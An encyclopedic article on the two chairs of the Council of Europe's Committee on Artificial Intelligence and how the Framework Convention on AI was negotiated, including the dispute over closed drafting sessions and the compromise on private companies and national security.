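# The chairs of the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)

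## The committee and the office of chair

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) was the body in which the governments of the Council of Europe negotiated the first legally binding international treaty on artificial intelligence. It worked from 2022 to the end of 2025 and had two chairs. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, chaired the negotiation. Mario Hernández Ramos, a professor of constitutional law at the Complutense University of Madrid, took over in September 2024, two weeks after the treaty opened for signature, and served until the committee's mandate ended. Both men had headed their countries' delegations from the first meeting.

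### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe is an international organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its best-known institution is the European Court of Human Rights. People often confuse it with the European Union, a separate organisation with 27 members and the same flag. All 27 EU states also belong to the Council of Europe, as do countries outside the Union such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, as it did with its AI Act. The Council of Europe cannot do this, but it can offer states a treaty, which binds those that agree to it.

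Under Article 17 of the Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), the Committee of Ministers, the decision-making body made up of the member states' governments, may set up committees for specific purposes. It gives each committee terms of reference, a short document that sets out its tasks, deadlines, budget and who may attend. A committee set up to draft a treaty negotiates the text and submits it to the Committee of Ministers. For the AI treaty, the Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, also reviewed the draft and published an opinion. The Committee of Ministers then adopts the text, which settles the wording but does not bind any state. States may then sign the treaty, but a state is bound only when it ratifies, meaning that it formally consents after obtaining any approval its constitution requires. The AI treaty enters into force after a three-month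 waiting period once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the Framework Convention), on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page. Each party must ensure that activities across the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets out seven principles for this: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, reliability, and safe innovation. Parties must also provide procedural safeguards, offer remedies to people whose human rights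 an AI system has violated, and assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. A Conference of the Parties, made up of the states bound by the convention, monitors how well they meet these duties. The convention sets duties for states and does not regulate particular technologies. The hardest question in the negotiation was how far those duties should extend to private companies and to national security.

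### From CAHAI to the CAI

The CAI's predecessor, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), had a mandate from 11 September 2019 to 31 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) describes its task as examining whether a legal framework was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists 129 representatives, including those of 47 member states (Russia was still a member), six observer states, nine international organisations and 26 internet companies. CAHAI's last chair was Gregor Strojin, a senior adviser at the Supreme Court of Slovenia. In April 2022 he presented CAHAI's paper on the possible elements of a legal framework to the CAI.

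The Committee of Ministers had written the CAI's terms of reference the previous November, as part of the Council of Europe's *Programme and Budget 2022-2025* (2021). The ministers called for "an international negotiation process" and an "appropriate legal instrument" on the development, design and application of AI systems, due on 15 November 2023. The instrument had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and be "conducive to innovation". The framework could include a binding instrument with general principles, and further binding or non-binding instruments for particular sectors, but the terms did not oblige the CAI to produce a treaty.

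The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022) records that the CAI, at its first meeting, unanimously recommended that the instrument be legally binding and open to interested non-member states.

In April 2023 the committee expressed concern about whether it could finish the treaty by its September deadline. In June it asked the chair and the secretariat to tell the ministers how many meetings it would need in 2024. The Council of Europe's new *Terms of reference of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) then moved the treaty deadline to 30 April 2024 and added a second task for the end of that year, a non-binding method for assessing the risks of AI systems, known as HUDERIA. The committee approved the draft treaty at its plenary of 11–14 March 2024, about six weeks before the new deadline.

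### Who sat in the committee and who could vote

Attendance at a plenary, the full meeting of the committee, fell into three classes.

| Class | Who belonged to it | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The 46 member states | One each |
| Participants | Other Council of Europe bodies; the European Union; Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States; organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO | None |
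| Observers | Israel and other non-member states; partner internet companies; civil society, professional and academic organisations | None |

Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States have observer status with the Council of Europe as a whole, so they formally counted as participants in the CAI. Israel had observer status with the CAI alone. In ordinary usage, all six were observer states. Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined during the talks, by October 2023, and the Committee of Ministers admitted Australia on 13 December 2023. While waiting for that decision, Australia had followed the plenary online a week earlier, in practice without speaking rights. By the Council of Europe's count, 11 non-member states took part in the negotiation, together with the EU and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry. Cameroon, Ecuador and Ghana appear only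 on the committee's later list of observers.

Governments controlled the admission of observers to the committee. Under the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2021)3 on intergovernmental committees and subordinate bodies* (2021), which contains the rules of procedure for all such committees, an organisation that wants observer status normally needs the committee's unanimous consent. A non-member state without observer status at the Council of Europe needs a two-thirds majority in the Committee of Ministers. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) from October of that year records that five organisations, including the European Broadcasting Union, presented themselves in a closed session to the heads of the member states' delegations, who admitted all five. Observers could make proposals, but the committee could vote on these only if a member state sponsored them.

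The CAI rarely voted because it was an ad hoc committee, the type the Committee of Ministers creates for a focused task. Ad hoc committees vote only on procedure. On substance they make unanimous recommendations or, if unanimity proves impossible, a majority recommendation that records the dissenting opinions. Steering committees, which are more permanent, can decide by two-thirds of the votes cast. A chair of the CAI therefore needed a text that 46 governments could accept, and preferably one that non-members would sign too, since the committee had recommended a treaty open to them.

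### What a chair can and cannot do

The chair is a government delegate elected by the other delegates. On the first ballot, a candidate needs the votes of two-thirds of the members entitled to vote; on the second, a simple majority of them; on the third, the most votes. An ad hoc committee elects its chair by show of hands unless a member asks for a secret ballot. The term is one year, and the committee may renew it once.

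The chair keeps the right to speak and vote for his own country, except where that country has an additional expert on the committee. The Council of Europe pays the travel costs of a second delegate from the chair's state, which makes it easier for someone else to speak for the government while the chair presides. In Rome, Juerg Lindenmann, a legal adviser at the Swiss foreign ministry, accompanied Schneider, but Switzerland still had one vote.

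A Bureau assists the chair. In the CAI it had nine members: the chair, the vice-chair and seven delegates from other countries. The Bureau prepares meetings and continues the work between them. It may not decide matters of substance for the committee, and it may draft text only occasionally and within limits. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), the Bureau met for two hours on 12 January 2024 to review the unsettled provisions and prepare that month's sessions of the plenary and the Drafting Group, the closed formation that negotiated the wording.

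The secretariat consists of Council of Europe staff, who work for the organisation's Secretary General and not for the chair. They convene the meetings, draft the agenda in close consultation with the chair, circulate the papers and write the meeting reports. The official account of what the two chairs said in meetings is therefore the secretariat's summary, which the committee then adopted. The ministers budgeted for one and a half staff posts for the CAI in 2022 and 2023.

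The Council of Europe's rules give the chair modest powers. He conducts the proceedings and sums up the conclusions when he thinks it necessary. He may call to order a speaker who strays from the subject or from the terms of reference. When the order of voting on competing proposals is unclear, he decides it. He may propose that a plenary meet by video, and written votes are sent out on his instruction. How much a chair uses these powers depends on the circumstances. In the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) on the January plenary, with two months left, Schneider asks delegations to bring no new proposals, to leave the passages printed in black unchanged and to spend their time finding compromises on the ones in red.

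None of those powers includes writing a treaty. The plenary gave the chair that task separately, one mandate at a time. In Rome it asked Schneider to prepare a draft text before its next meeting, as well as a plan for communicating the committee's work. In June 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023), it asked him to produce a new consolidated draft by the end of the month with the secretariat's help. At the same meeting, he and the secretariat also proposed a timetable and a way of organising the remaining work. The committee could also take over the drafting. By December 2023, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2023) for that month, the aim was a draft "prepared by the CAI (not the Chair and Secretariat)" as the basis for the final reading.

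Chairs also speak for their committee elsewhere. The working groups of the Committee of Ministers may invite them to report on progress. A vice-chair can also represent the committee, as Strojin did for the CAI in May 2023 at a Parliamentary Assembly round table on AI and disinformation.

A chair has no power to decide the outcome. The rules give the chair no casting vote, and the committee only recommends texts for the ministers to adopt. A chair also cannot commit any state to the result, including his own. Nine states and the European Union signed the Framework Convention on the first day in Vilnius, but Switzerland, the home state of the then chair, did not sign until March 2025.

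### The two terms of office

The CAI held its first meeting in Rome from 4 to 6 April 2022. It elected Schneider as chair and Strojin as vice-chair, each for a one-year term, renewable once. Strojin had led the CAI's predecessor, CAHAI. Hernández Ramos joined the Bureau for two years.

The committee renewed both posts "for a second term of one year" at its plenary of 19–21 April 2023 (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2023). The rules did not allow a third term, and the second ended in April 2024.

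Schneider nevertheless remained chair until September 2024, and the published decisions do not show on what basis. The Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024) from the January plenary contains no election or extension. Neither does the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2024) from the March plenary, which approved the treaty and left the next meeting for "a later date". The rules would have let the committee ask the ministers for a waiver in exceptional circumstances, but neither list contains such a request. Most likely, Schneider stayed on because the committee did not hold another plenary until 17 September, so it could not elect anyone before then. Strojin could not simply take over because his own second term had expired along with Schneider's. An extension by written procedure remains possible, though the report of the September plenary does not mention one.

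Digital Watch, a service that tracks digital policy, noted over the summer in *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* that a new chair was due in September. Schneider opened the plenary of 17–19 September as chair. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024), Hanne Juncher, the Council of Europe director responsible, then told the delegates that the mandates of the chair, the vice-chair and seven Bureau members "were up". The committee elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider as vice-chair. Strojin left the Bureau.

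The terms were longer this time, with both men due to serve a little over 15 months, until the committee's mandate expired on 31 December 2025. The 2021 rules set a chair's term at one year, but the Council of Europe's *General overview* of its committees refers to a later, consolidated version, and an amendment may account for the difference. Schneider chaired the committee for about 29 months and Hernández Ramos for about 15. In April 2026 the members of the successor committee, CDNET, elected Hernández Ramos to lead it too.

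## How Thomas Schneider organised the drafting, and the dispute over closed sessions

### Schneider's career and his view of the treaty

Before AI, Thomas Schneider worked in internet governance, where governments discuss rules alongside companies, engineers and campaign groups. He has coordinated Switzerland's work on the UN World Summit on the Information Society since 2003, according to RegHorizon's short biography, *Thomas Schneider*. From 2014 to 2017 he chaired the committee that represents governments in ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names. There he negotiated a compromise among governments over the reform that ended American oversight of the internet's central address records. He chaired the Council of Europe's steering committee on media and the information society in 2018 and 2019, and later sat on CAHAI's bureau. By 2026 he was co-director of international affairs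 at OFCOM, the Swiss communications office, and vice-chair of CDNET, according to the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider highlights practical implementation of AI governance at WSIS Forum* (2026).

Schneider often compares AI to engines. In a 2024 essay for Chatham House, a London policy institute, he wrote that no country has a single "engine law". Countries have separate rules for the machines that engines power, the people who operate them, the fuel and the roads, and these rules vary from place to place. He expects AI to need a similar mix of rules, with the Framework Convention as their common base.

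Schneider takes the same approach to rights. In remarks printed in *AI Governance Day*, a publication of the UN telecommunications agency ITU, he said the negotiators drafted the treaty "not in a spirit to create new human rights" but to apply existing protections wherever people use AI. In the Chatham House essay he said, more narrowly, that the parties did not intend to create "substantive" new human rights. That wording allows for new procedural rights, such as a right to be told that a machine is involved, and the first draft he presented contained several.

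### The zero draft

The plenary asked Schneider in April 2022 to prepare a text, but he could not circulate it at once because the Committee of Ministers was still discussing what kind of instrument it wanted. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) of the Bureau's first meeting, on 24 May, notes that delegations could receive the draft only by the end of June. The Bureau approved a roadmap with six more plenaries for the negotiation. On 30 June the ministers told the CAI to proceed quickly with a legally binding convention.

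Schneider and the secretariat prepared a "zero draft", a starting point that no government had yet agreed to, and presented it at the second plenary in Strasbourg on 21–23 September 2022. The Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2023) on that meeting describes a preamble and five chapters, with most of the ideas drawn from CAHAI's paper. The chapters covered general provisions, principles, risk and impact assessment, monitoring and cooperation, and final provisions such as signature and entry into force.

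The chapter on principles included a duty to record the use of AI systems and a right to see those records. People would also have had a right to know when they were interacting with an AI system and a right to human control over decisions affecting their rights. National law would have determined how they exercised these rights. The chapter on risk defined practices that states might prohibit, including some kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). It also allowed for a moratorium or ban on other systems that posed an unacceptable risk.

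Delegations had sent in written comments by early September. At the plenary, Schneider went through the preamble and the first four chapters one at a time and asked for questions, preferably general ones. Several were about what basic terms such as "AI system" and "life cycle" meant, and whether the treaty would cover research. Some delegations, notably from outside Europe, wanted to settle the general direction before going into detail, and warned against writing the treaty from a purely European point of view.

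### The Drafting Group

The September plenary discussed how to negotiate the zero draft before opening it. Some delegations wanted a small, specialised drafting group, and wanted to publish a text only after agreeing on its main elements. Others preferred several working groups covering different subjects in parallel, which sceptics thought would be very hard to coordinate. The committee chose a single Drafting Group, made up of potential parties to the treaty, to prepare the text and report to the plenary.

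Only states and the European Union could expect to become parties, so this rule gave seats to the United States, Canada and Japan but not to companies or non-governmental organisations. The zero draft remained restricted. As a concession to openness, the committee again sent delegations a short outline of the planned instrument, which each was free to publish.

The group's first task was the final provisions, which it examined during the third plenary, on 11–13 January 2023. By then Schneider had a revised zero draft, which took account of comments from all delegations, including observers. Academic researchers obtained a version dated 6 January, five days before the meeting (*Council of Europe Draft Convention on AI*), and Schneider apologised to the plenary for the short notice. He asked delegations only whether they could use the text, and the order of its chapters, as the basis for their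 work from the fourth plenary on. They agreed, without committing themselves to anything in it, and told the secretariat to send documents well in advance in future.

Schneider also set out how the plenary and the Drafting Group would work together. Each meeting of the group would fall between two plenaries:

1. At the first plenary, everyone, including observers, could comment and propose wording.
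2. The Drafting Group would then meet in private and negotiate the text.
3. Within a few days, all participants in the plenary would receive the group's proposed text and the reasons for its changes.
4. They could send comments and new wording until the next plenary, and raise them again there.

The final provisions went through this cycle first. The group worked on them in January, and the next plenary opened on 1 February, so observers had less than three weeks to study the result and consult their members.

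### The letter from civil society

Six observer organisations had written to Schneider to object to the composition of the Drafting Group. They were AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the Istanbul Bar Association and the Conference of International Non-Governmental Organisations (CINGO), which represents such organisations within the Council of Europe. According to the Council of Europe's report of the January plenary, they complained of "having been excluded" and asked the committee to include them in the group or at least let them watch.

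At the meeting, their representatives pressed for passive attendance, the more modest request. CINGO added that it had a special status with the Council of Europe. Four member states, which the report does not name, supported letting non-state groups observe the drafting more closely.

Schneider first answered on procedure. He said the committee had already decided the matter in September, so it was up to the voting members to consider whether to revise that decision. This put the burden on those who wanted a change, and only four of the 46 members had spoken in favour of one.

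Schneider said that the Council of Europe involved outside groups in treaty negotiations, but that this had never meant opening every step to everyone. He said that civil society, academics and industry had helped shape CAHAI's proposals, that the zero draft incorporated those proposals, and that the revised draft also reflected observers' comments. Observers would continue to have a say through the cycle of plenaries, which he described as inclusive and consistent with long-established practice between governments.

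The committee noted the concerns, upheld the September decision and endorsed Schneider's working method. At the same meeting it admitted four more organisations as observers, including the European consumer organisation BEUC.

Later that month, seven organisations addressed the treaty's content in the *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023), which Access Now published. They supported a global convention and asked the drafters to treat CAHAI's paper as the baseline for protecting human rights.

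### Two accounts of who closed the drafting

The news site Euractiv gave a different account of the September decision, which the civil liberties group Statewatch relayed in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. According to Euractiv, the United States asked for a closed drafting committee to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv reported that the secretariat recorded this proposal in the minutes as a decision, although the CAI had not formally made one. Anonymous sources told Euractiv that the United States had put pressure on the secretariat, which wanted an American signature on the treaty.

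The Council of Europe's list of decisions from the September plenary contradicts the claim that there was no formal decision. In the list, dated 23 September 2022, the last day of the meeting, the committee establishes the Drafting Group and limits it to potential parties (item 5), then adopts the list itself (final item). When the Bureau planned the January meeting, it also referred to the group "as agreed" at the second plenary.

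The full report of the September meeting records the same decision, but it is weaker evidence because it is dated 13 January 2023, the last day of the plenary at which the organisations complained, and the committee adopted it there "as amended". Euractiv's sources may have been referring to an earlier version of that report, or may have meant that delegates let the decision through without much discussion. Either way, the committee adopted the decision in September and confirmed it in January.

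Under the September wording, the group was "composed of" potential parties, which excluded others from membership but did not settle whether they could attend and listen. The six organisations therefore had a reasonable case for raising passive attendance in January, and the committee did not clearly refuse it until then.

Neither September document names the delegations that wanted a closed group. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) draws on seven interviews, including two with members of the CAI's Bureau and one with a representative of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Hoxtell found that the United States and the United Kingdom pushed for confidentiality and that some EU member states sided with them. The Commission had at first favoured open drafting but gave way. These findings support Euractiv's account of who wanted the closure, except that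 the United States was one of several governments behind it. The United States had no vote on the decision. Euractiv's anonymous sources are still the only evidence for the alleged pressure on the secretariat.

### Transparency standards against treaty practice

The critics argued that the Council of Europe was breaking its own standards. Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes wrote in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) that civil society had attended all of CAHAI's meetings for two years, and that closing the sessions was at odds with the CAI's terms of reference. Asena Soydaş, in *Three facts about the Council of Europe's international negotiations* (2024), pointed to the organisation's 2017 guidelines on civil participation in political decision-making.

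These texts do not show that the closed group broke a rule. The terms of reference required an inclusive consultation process, and under the revised terms of 2023 the committee was to help strengthen "meaningful engagement" with civil society "where relevant". A committee can consult people without admitting them to its drafting sessions. The guidelines contain a commitment, but they give no organisation a right to attend.

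The critics have a stronger argument from precedent. Hickok and colleagues contrasted the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which governments negotiated largely among themselves, with its modernised data protection convention (Convention 108+), which civil society helped negotiate. If both methods are accepted practice at the Council, precedent allowed Schneider's closed group but did not require it. The comparison is limited because Convention 108+ updated an existing treaty, while the CAI was writing a new one and hoped to bring in the United States.

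Schneider gave further reasons in 2024. In the Chatham House essay, he explained that states had drafted the articles because they would need their parliaments' approval to ratify. This is a good reason for leaving the final wording to governments, but it does not explain why others could not watch. He explained that in Swissinfo's *AI regulation*, saying that "the delegates need an environment they feel comfortable in" because only then could they compromise and convince their governments that they had fought as hard as they could. One of Hoxtell's interviewees on the Bureau also said that leaks had complicated the talks.

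Leaks continued after the sessions were closed to observers. In June 2023 Euractiv again reported on the talks in Luca Bertuzzi's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty*, which described a push by some governments to turn rights such as data protection into looser "principles". Delegates may still have spoken more freely without observers present, but there is no way to measure that.

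Schneider's cycle of plenaries only partly made up for the closed sessions, as it was supposed to do. Observers received drafts, but Hoxtell's interviewees said they had little time to comment and often had to repeat written points aloud in the plenary to make sure they were noticed. Soydaş complained that observers could not see which government had proposed which change. Confidentiality was also a problem for organisations that speak for many members. The International Chamber of Commerce planned to share the text with companies as it developed, according to its *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A private-sector representative later told Hoxtell that the group's papers were classified, which made it harder to gather members' views. The committee did publish the revised zero draft in February 2023 and a consolidated draft that July.

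Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure the treaty's requirement for risk and impact assessments and the language on environmental impact in its explanatory report. Schneider was right that the rules allowed a closed group and that outsiders could still contribute. But the critics' request to sit in without speaking was modest, and the only serious objection was that negotiators might be less candid in front of observers.

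### The EU's mandate and the timetable

The European Union held up the talks for a different reason. Its institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and the Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with it. In August 2022, after the zero draft went out, the Commission wrote to EU governments telling them not to engage further, according to Euractiv reporting that Statewatch relayed.

At the September plenary, the EU delegation explained that the Commission and member states could only ask questions, not take official positions, until the EU had a negotiating mandate. EU countries held 27 of the committee's 46 votes, so more than half of the voting members could not negotiate. CADE's *Civil society organisations urge EU not to delay development* describes a joint statement in which eight civil society organisations criticised the delay.

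The CAI had planned its next plenary for 23–25 November but moved it to January after several delegations asked for a postponement, citing clashes with other events and the need to coordinate their positions at home. On 21 November, two days before the original meeting would have opened, the Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's governments, authorised the Commission to negotiate. The mandate covered matters on which only the EU, not its member states, may act.

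Interviewees, including a Commission representative, told Hoxtell that officials had deliberately slowed the talks until they had this mandate. Hoxtell concludes that negotiations did not begin in earnest until the spring of 2023. Schneider's essay, however, refers to 19 months of "intense negotiations" up to March 2024, which puts their start at about August 2022, when delegations were still commenting on the zero draft.

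Hickok and colleagues thought the link with the AI Act had also led officials from economic ministries to replace human rights experts in Strasbourg. The attendance list for September 2022 is more mixed. Ireland and Austria sent officials from their economic ministries, but Germany, Denmark and Portugal sent theirs from justice ministries.

In January 2023 the secretariat still expected negotiations to end that September, two months before the formal deadline. The committee finished its first reading in mid-2023. According to *Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), governments still had to agree on the treaty's scope, how detailed its obligations should be and how to identify risks. The Drafting Group held informal meetings from July to prepare for the October plenary. A second reading followed in December, the same month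 the EU reached its political deal on the AI Act.

The following February Schneider told ANSA (2024), the Italian news agency, that the convention was "close to finalisation". The committee agreed on the text on 14 March, about six months later than the secretariat had expected and four months after the original deadline. The EU's late start explains part of that delay, because the committee lost the November plenary and most of its first autumn. But the EU had its mandate for more than a year before the talks ended, and disagreements over what the treaty should cover took up most of the remaining months.

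## The dispute over private companies and national security

Governments argued about the treaty's scope from the first draft to the last session. They had to decide whether it should cover AI that companies build and use for their own business, or only AI that public bodies use, directly or through contractors. They also had to decide whether to exempt national security, national defence and research. Excluding companies would have left out many systems that affect people's lives, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, but including companies risked losing the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies.

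### The positions and the reasons for them

The United States led the governments that wanted to exclude private companies from the treaty, or to cover them only where a state chose to. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a note by the American law firm Akin, names Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as allies of the United States on this issue and reports that these countries threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* gives the same list without Israel. Akin describes all five countries as observers, but the United Kingdom is a member state and had a vote. The other four had no vote, so their influence came from threatening not to sign.

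The committee's meeting reports do not link arguments to countries, so these governments' own reasons are hard to establish. American industry did publish its reasons. On 24 January 2024, during the January plenary, the software industry association SIIA and two other trade groups, Chamber of Progress and Developers Alliance, wrote to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken, urging him not to accept binding standards for companies (SIIA, 2024). They pointed out that Congress had hundreds of AI bills before it and had not settled on an approach. Leading companies had already promised the White House that they would submit new systems to outside testing and label AI-generated content, and the groups feared that treaty obligations would conflict with those promises.

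The groups also expected European governments to use the treaty against American firms. They cited the EU's Digital Markets Act, under which the European Commission had singled out six companies, five of them American and none European. This argument is weak, because the Council of Europe cannot regulate companies and American authorities would have written any rules that the treaty required in the United States. The groups' point about timing is stronger, because a treaty with duties for companies would have committed the United States before its lawmakers had decided what they wanted.

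The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies, and this was in its interest. Its AI Act, then close to adoption, would regulate companies in Europe anyway, so the treaty would add few obligations for them. If the treaty covered only the public sector, their competitors abroad would have no obligations under it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, called for a common legal framework and a level playing field "in Europe and beyond", according to a summary by Digital Policy Alert.

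Civil society groups wanted the same rules for the public and private sectors. About 50 organisations signed ARTICLE 19's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* in early 2024. They argued that companies provide most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty that let states exclude companies would give people very little protection.

The groups also opposed blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They had told Schneider and the secretariat this in a letter of 4 July 2023, which ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) describes. ECNL, a legal non-profit, represented CINGO in the committee. CINGO based its case on the European Convention on Human Rights, which every member state must ratify. According to ECNL's summary, that convention has no blanket exemption for national security. It lets states restrict rights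 on security grounds only where the law provides for the restriction and the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

None of these accounts names the states that wanted the security exemption. They may not have been the states that wanted companies left out, since, as ARTICLE 19 pointed out, the EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption.

### From one broad rule to a list of options

Schneider's drafts began with a broad scope. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), marked as a proposal by the chair, treated public and private actors alike and exempted only national defence. After the September 2022 plenary, the International Chamber of Commerce told its members in its *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it would closely watch how the treaty applied to the private sector.

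The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the scope but softened some of the duties. In areas such as health, housing, employment and finance, it would have required states to ensure that AI use complied with any human rights duties the law already placed on public and private actors.

From February 2023 it is harder to tell who proposed what. According to the Council of Europe's *4th Plenary Meeting Report* (2023), Schneider told delegates that recent leaks, some of which revealed delegations' positions, were unacceptable. The secretariat raised the classification of the committee's documents from "restricted" to "confidential". The drafts the committee later published show the competing wordings but not which governments proposed them.

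In July Schneider and the secretariat tried neutral wording. The scope article in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, without mentioning who was using it. For the first time, it also exempted research, unless researchers tested or used a system in ways that could interfere with rights. The article no longer exempted defence, but elsewhere the draft allowed exceptions to the treaty's principles for defence, national security and other purposes, only if a state's own law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee had not yet discussed any of this wording.

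Despite the formula, delegations at the October plenary again disagreed about companies and about how to treat national security, according to the Council of Europe's *7th Plenary Meeting Report* (2023). They also raised the organisation's founding Statute, which places defence outside its remit. The Drafting Group asked Schneider and the secretariat to prepare proposals before an online meeting on 14 November. The public reports do not describe those proposals. In December, according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting Report* (2023), delegations discussed whether to add an "opt-out" to the options on public and private scope.

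Ten days after that plenary, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out three options for companies:

- **Option A** kept the July approach and drew no distinction between public and private actors.
- **Option B** applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them. For other private entities, states would take "appropriate steps" to realise it.
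- **Option C** started with the same broad scope as Option A, but later clauses would have required states to address risks from private entities only "progressively".

None of them contained the opt-out that delegations had just discussed.

The same draft contained four alternative wordings on national security. Under two nearly identical versions, a state did not have to apply the treaty to AI that protected its "essential" security interests, if its activities complied with international law. A third preserved a state's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary". The strictest allowed a state to restrict the treaty's application only if the AI activities were necessary to protect essential security interests.

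All four wordings referred to international human rights law, so the open letter overstated the case when it warned of an "unconditional waiving" of safeguards. Still, most would have let states exempt security uses from the treaty's own rules on matters such as risk assessment and remedies.

### The stalemate and the final session

By the January 2024 plenary, the two sides were arguing about whether the treaty should cover companies by default. Akin reported that the United States and its allies wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover only public bodies unless a state chose to add companies. The EU proposed an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover both public bodies and companies unless a state chose to exclude companies. Either version would have let the United States exclude companies, but an opt-out would have made full coverage the norm and forced any state that rejected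 it to do so openly.

Akin called the result a stalemate that the EU and the United States would largely have to resolve between themselves. Its note is second-hand and is dated about two weeks before the meeting it describes. The Council of Europe's *9th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024) confirms that questions of scope were still open, including those about companies, national security and defence. It mentions a revised draft and a summary of the Drafting Group's discussion, which participants received on 19 January, but it does not explain what had changed on scope.

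Schneider opened the final session on 11 March by arguing that growing pressure on human rights and democracy made a comprehensive agreement crucial. The Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting Report* (2024) records that he asked everyone to show "the necessary flexibility". Hanne Juncher said that only a few provisions remained open, while CADE described the treaty that week as close to collapse. These accounts are compatible, since disagreement over one clause could have cost the treaty its most powerful signatory.

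The Drafting Group revised the text during the session and the plenary approved it. The meeting report does not record who proposed the compromise on scope or what part Schneider played in it. Global Partners Digital attended as an observer, but its *The world's first treaty on AI* (2024) still relies on leaks and press reports for the American position. The drafts and reports show that Schneider proposed broad coverage three times and that governments replaced it with a more flexible arrangement, but not whether he resisted that change or helped to design it.

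### What Article 3 requires

Article 3 of the treaty, as opened for signature, contains the settlement (Council of Europe, 2024). The explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out how the drafters understood each clause, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

Article 3(1)(a) requires states to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors that work on their behalf. This includes companies that sort benefit claims under a government contract and private providers of public services.

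Article 3(1)(b) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from all other private activity in a way that fits the treaty's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, a party must declare how it will do this. It can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, a state may use voluntary measures and need not pass new laws, but it cannot merely acknowledge the risks. It also may not use the clause to limit its existing international human rights obligations.

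This arrangement has no default, so it is neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. Its separate treatment of public and private actors resembles Option B from December. The phrase about addressing risks and impacts comes from Option C, without the word "progressively". The United States avoided having to apply the treaty's detailed obligations to its companies, and the EU secured a duty concerning companies that binds every party.

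Parties may also amend their declarations "at any time". According to the explanatory report, states that choose other measures are expected to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves, but the clause does not prevent a state from moving in the opposite direction.

The national security exemption in Article 3(2) is looser than the December wordings it most resembles. Those covered only "essential" security interests, and only "if" the activities complied with international law. The final text covers activities "related to the protection of" any national security interests, "with the understanding that" they comply with international law and respect the state's democratic institutions. A state that broke human rights law would still be in breach of that law, but it is less clear than under the December wordings that it could lose the exemption.

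The explanatory report limits the exemption to activities that actually concern national security, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. The treaty still covers ordinary police work, such as using a face recognition system to investigate burglaries, but a state need not apply it when an intelligence agency uses the same system to find foreign spies.

Article 3(3) exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, the treaty should in principle apply to it and to how it was designed. Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether, in words taken from the Council of Europe's Statute. Schneider's first draft had also exempted defence, and the limits on the organisation's remit left little room to include it.

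### One hiring system under three declarations

Suppose a private company uses AI to rank job applicants and rejects a woman because the system gave her a low score for a gap in her employment history. The explanatory report lists staff recruitment among the uses that could lead to human rights violations. If the company were recruiting for a ministry under contract, Article 3(1)(a) would apply in every party, but because it is hiring for itself, how the convention applies depends on the state's declaration.

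By October 2026, three parties or signatories had made declarations about companies, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

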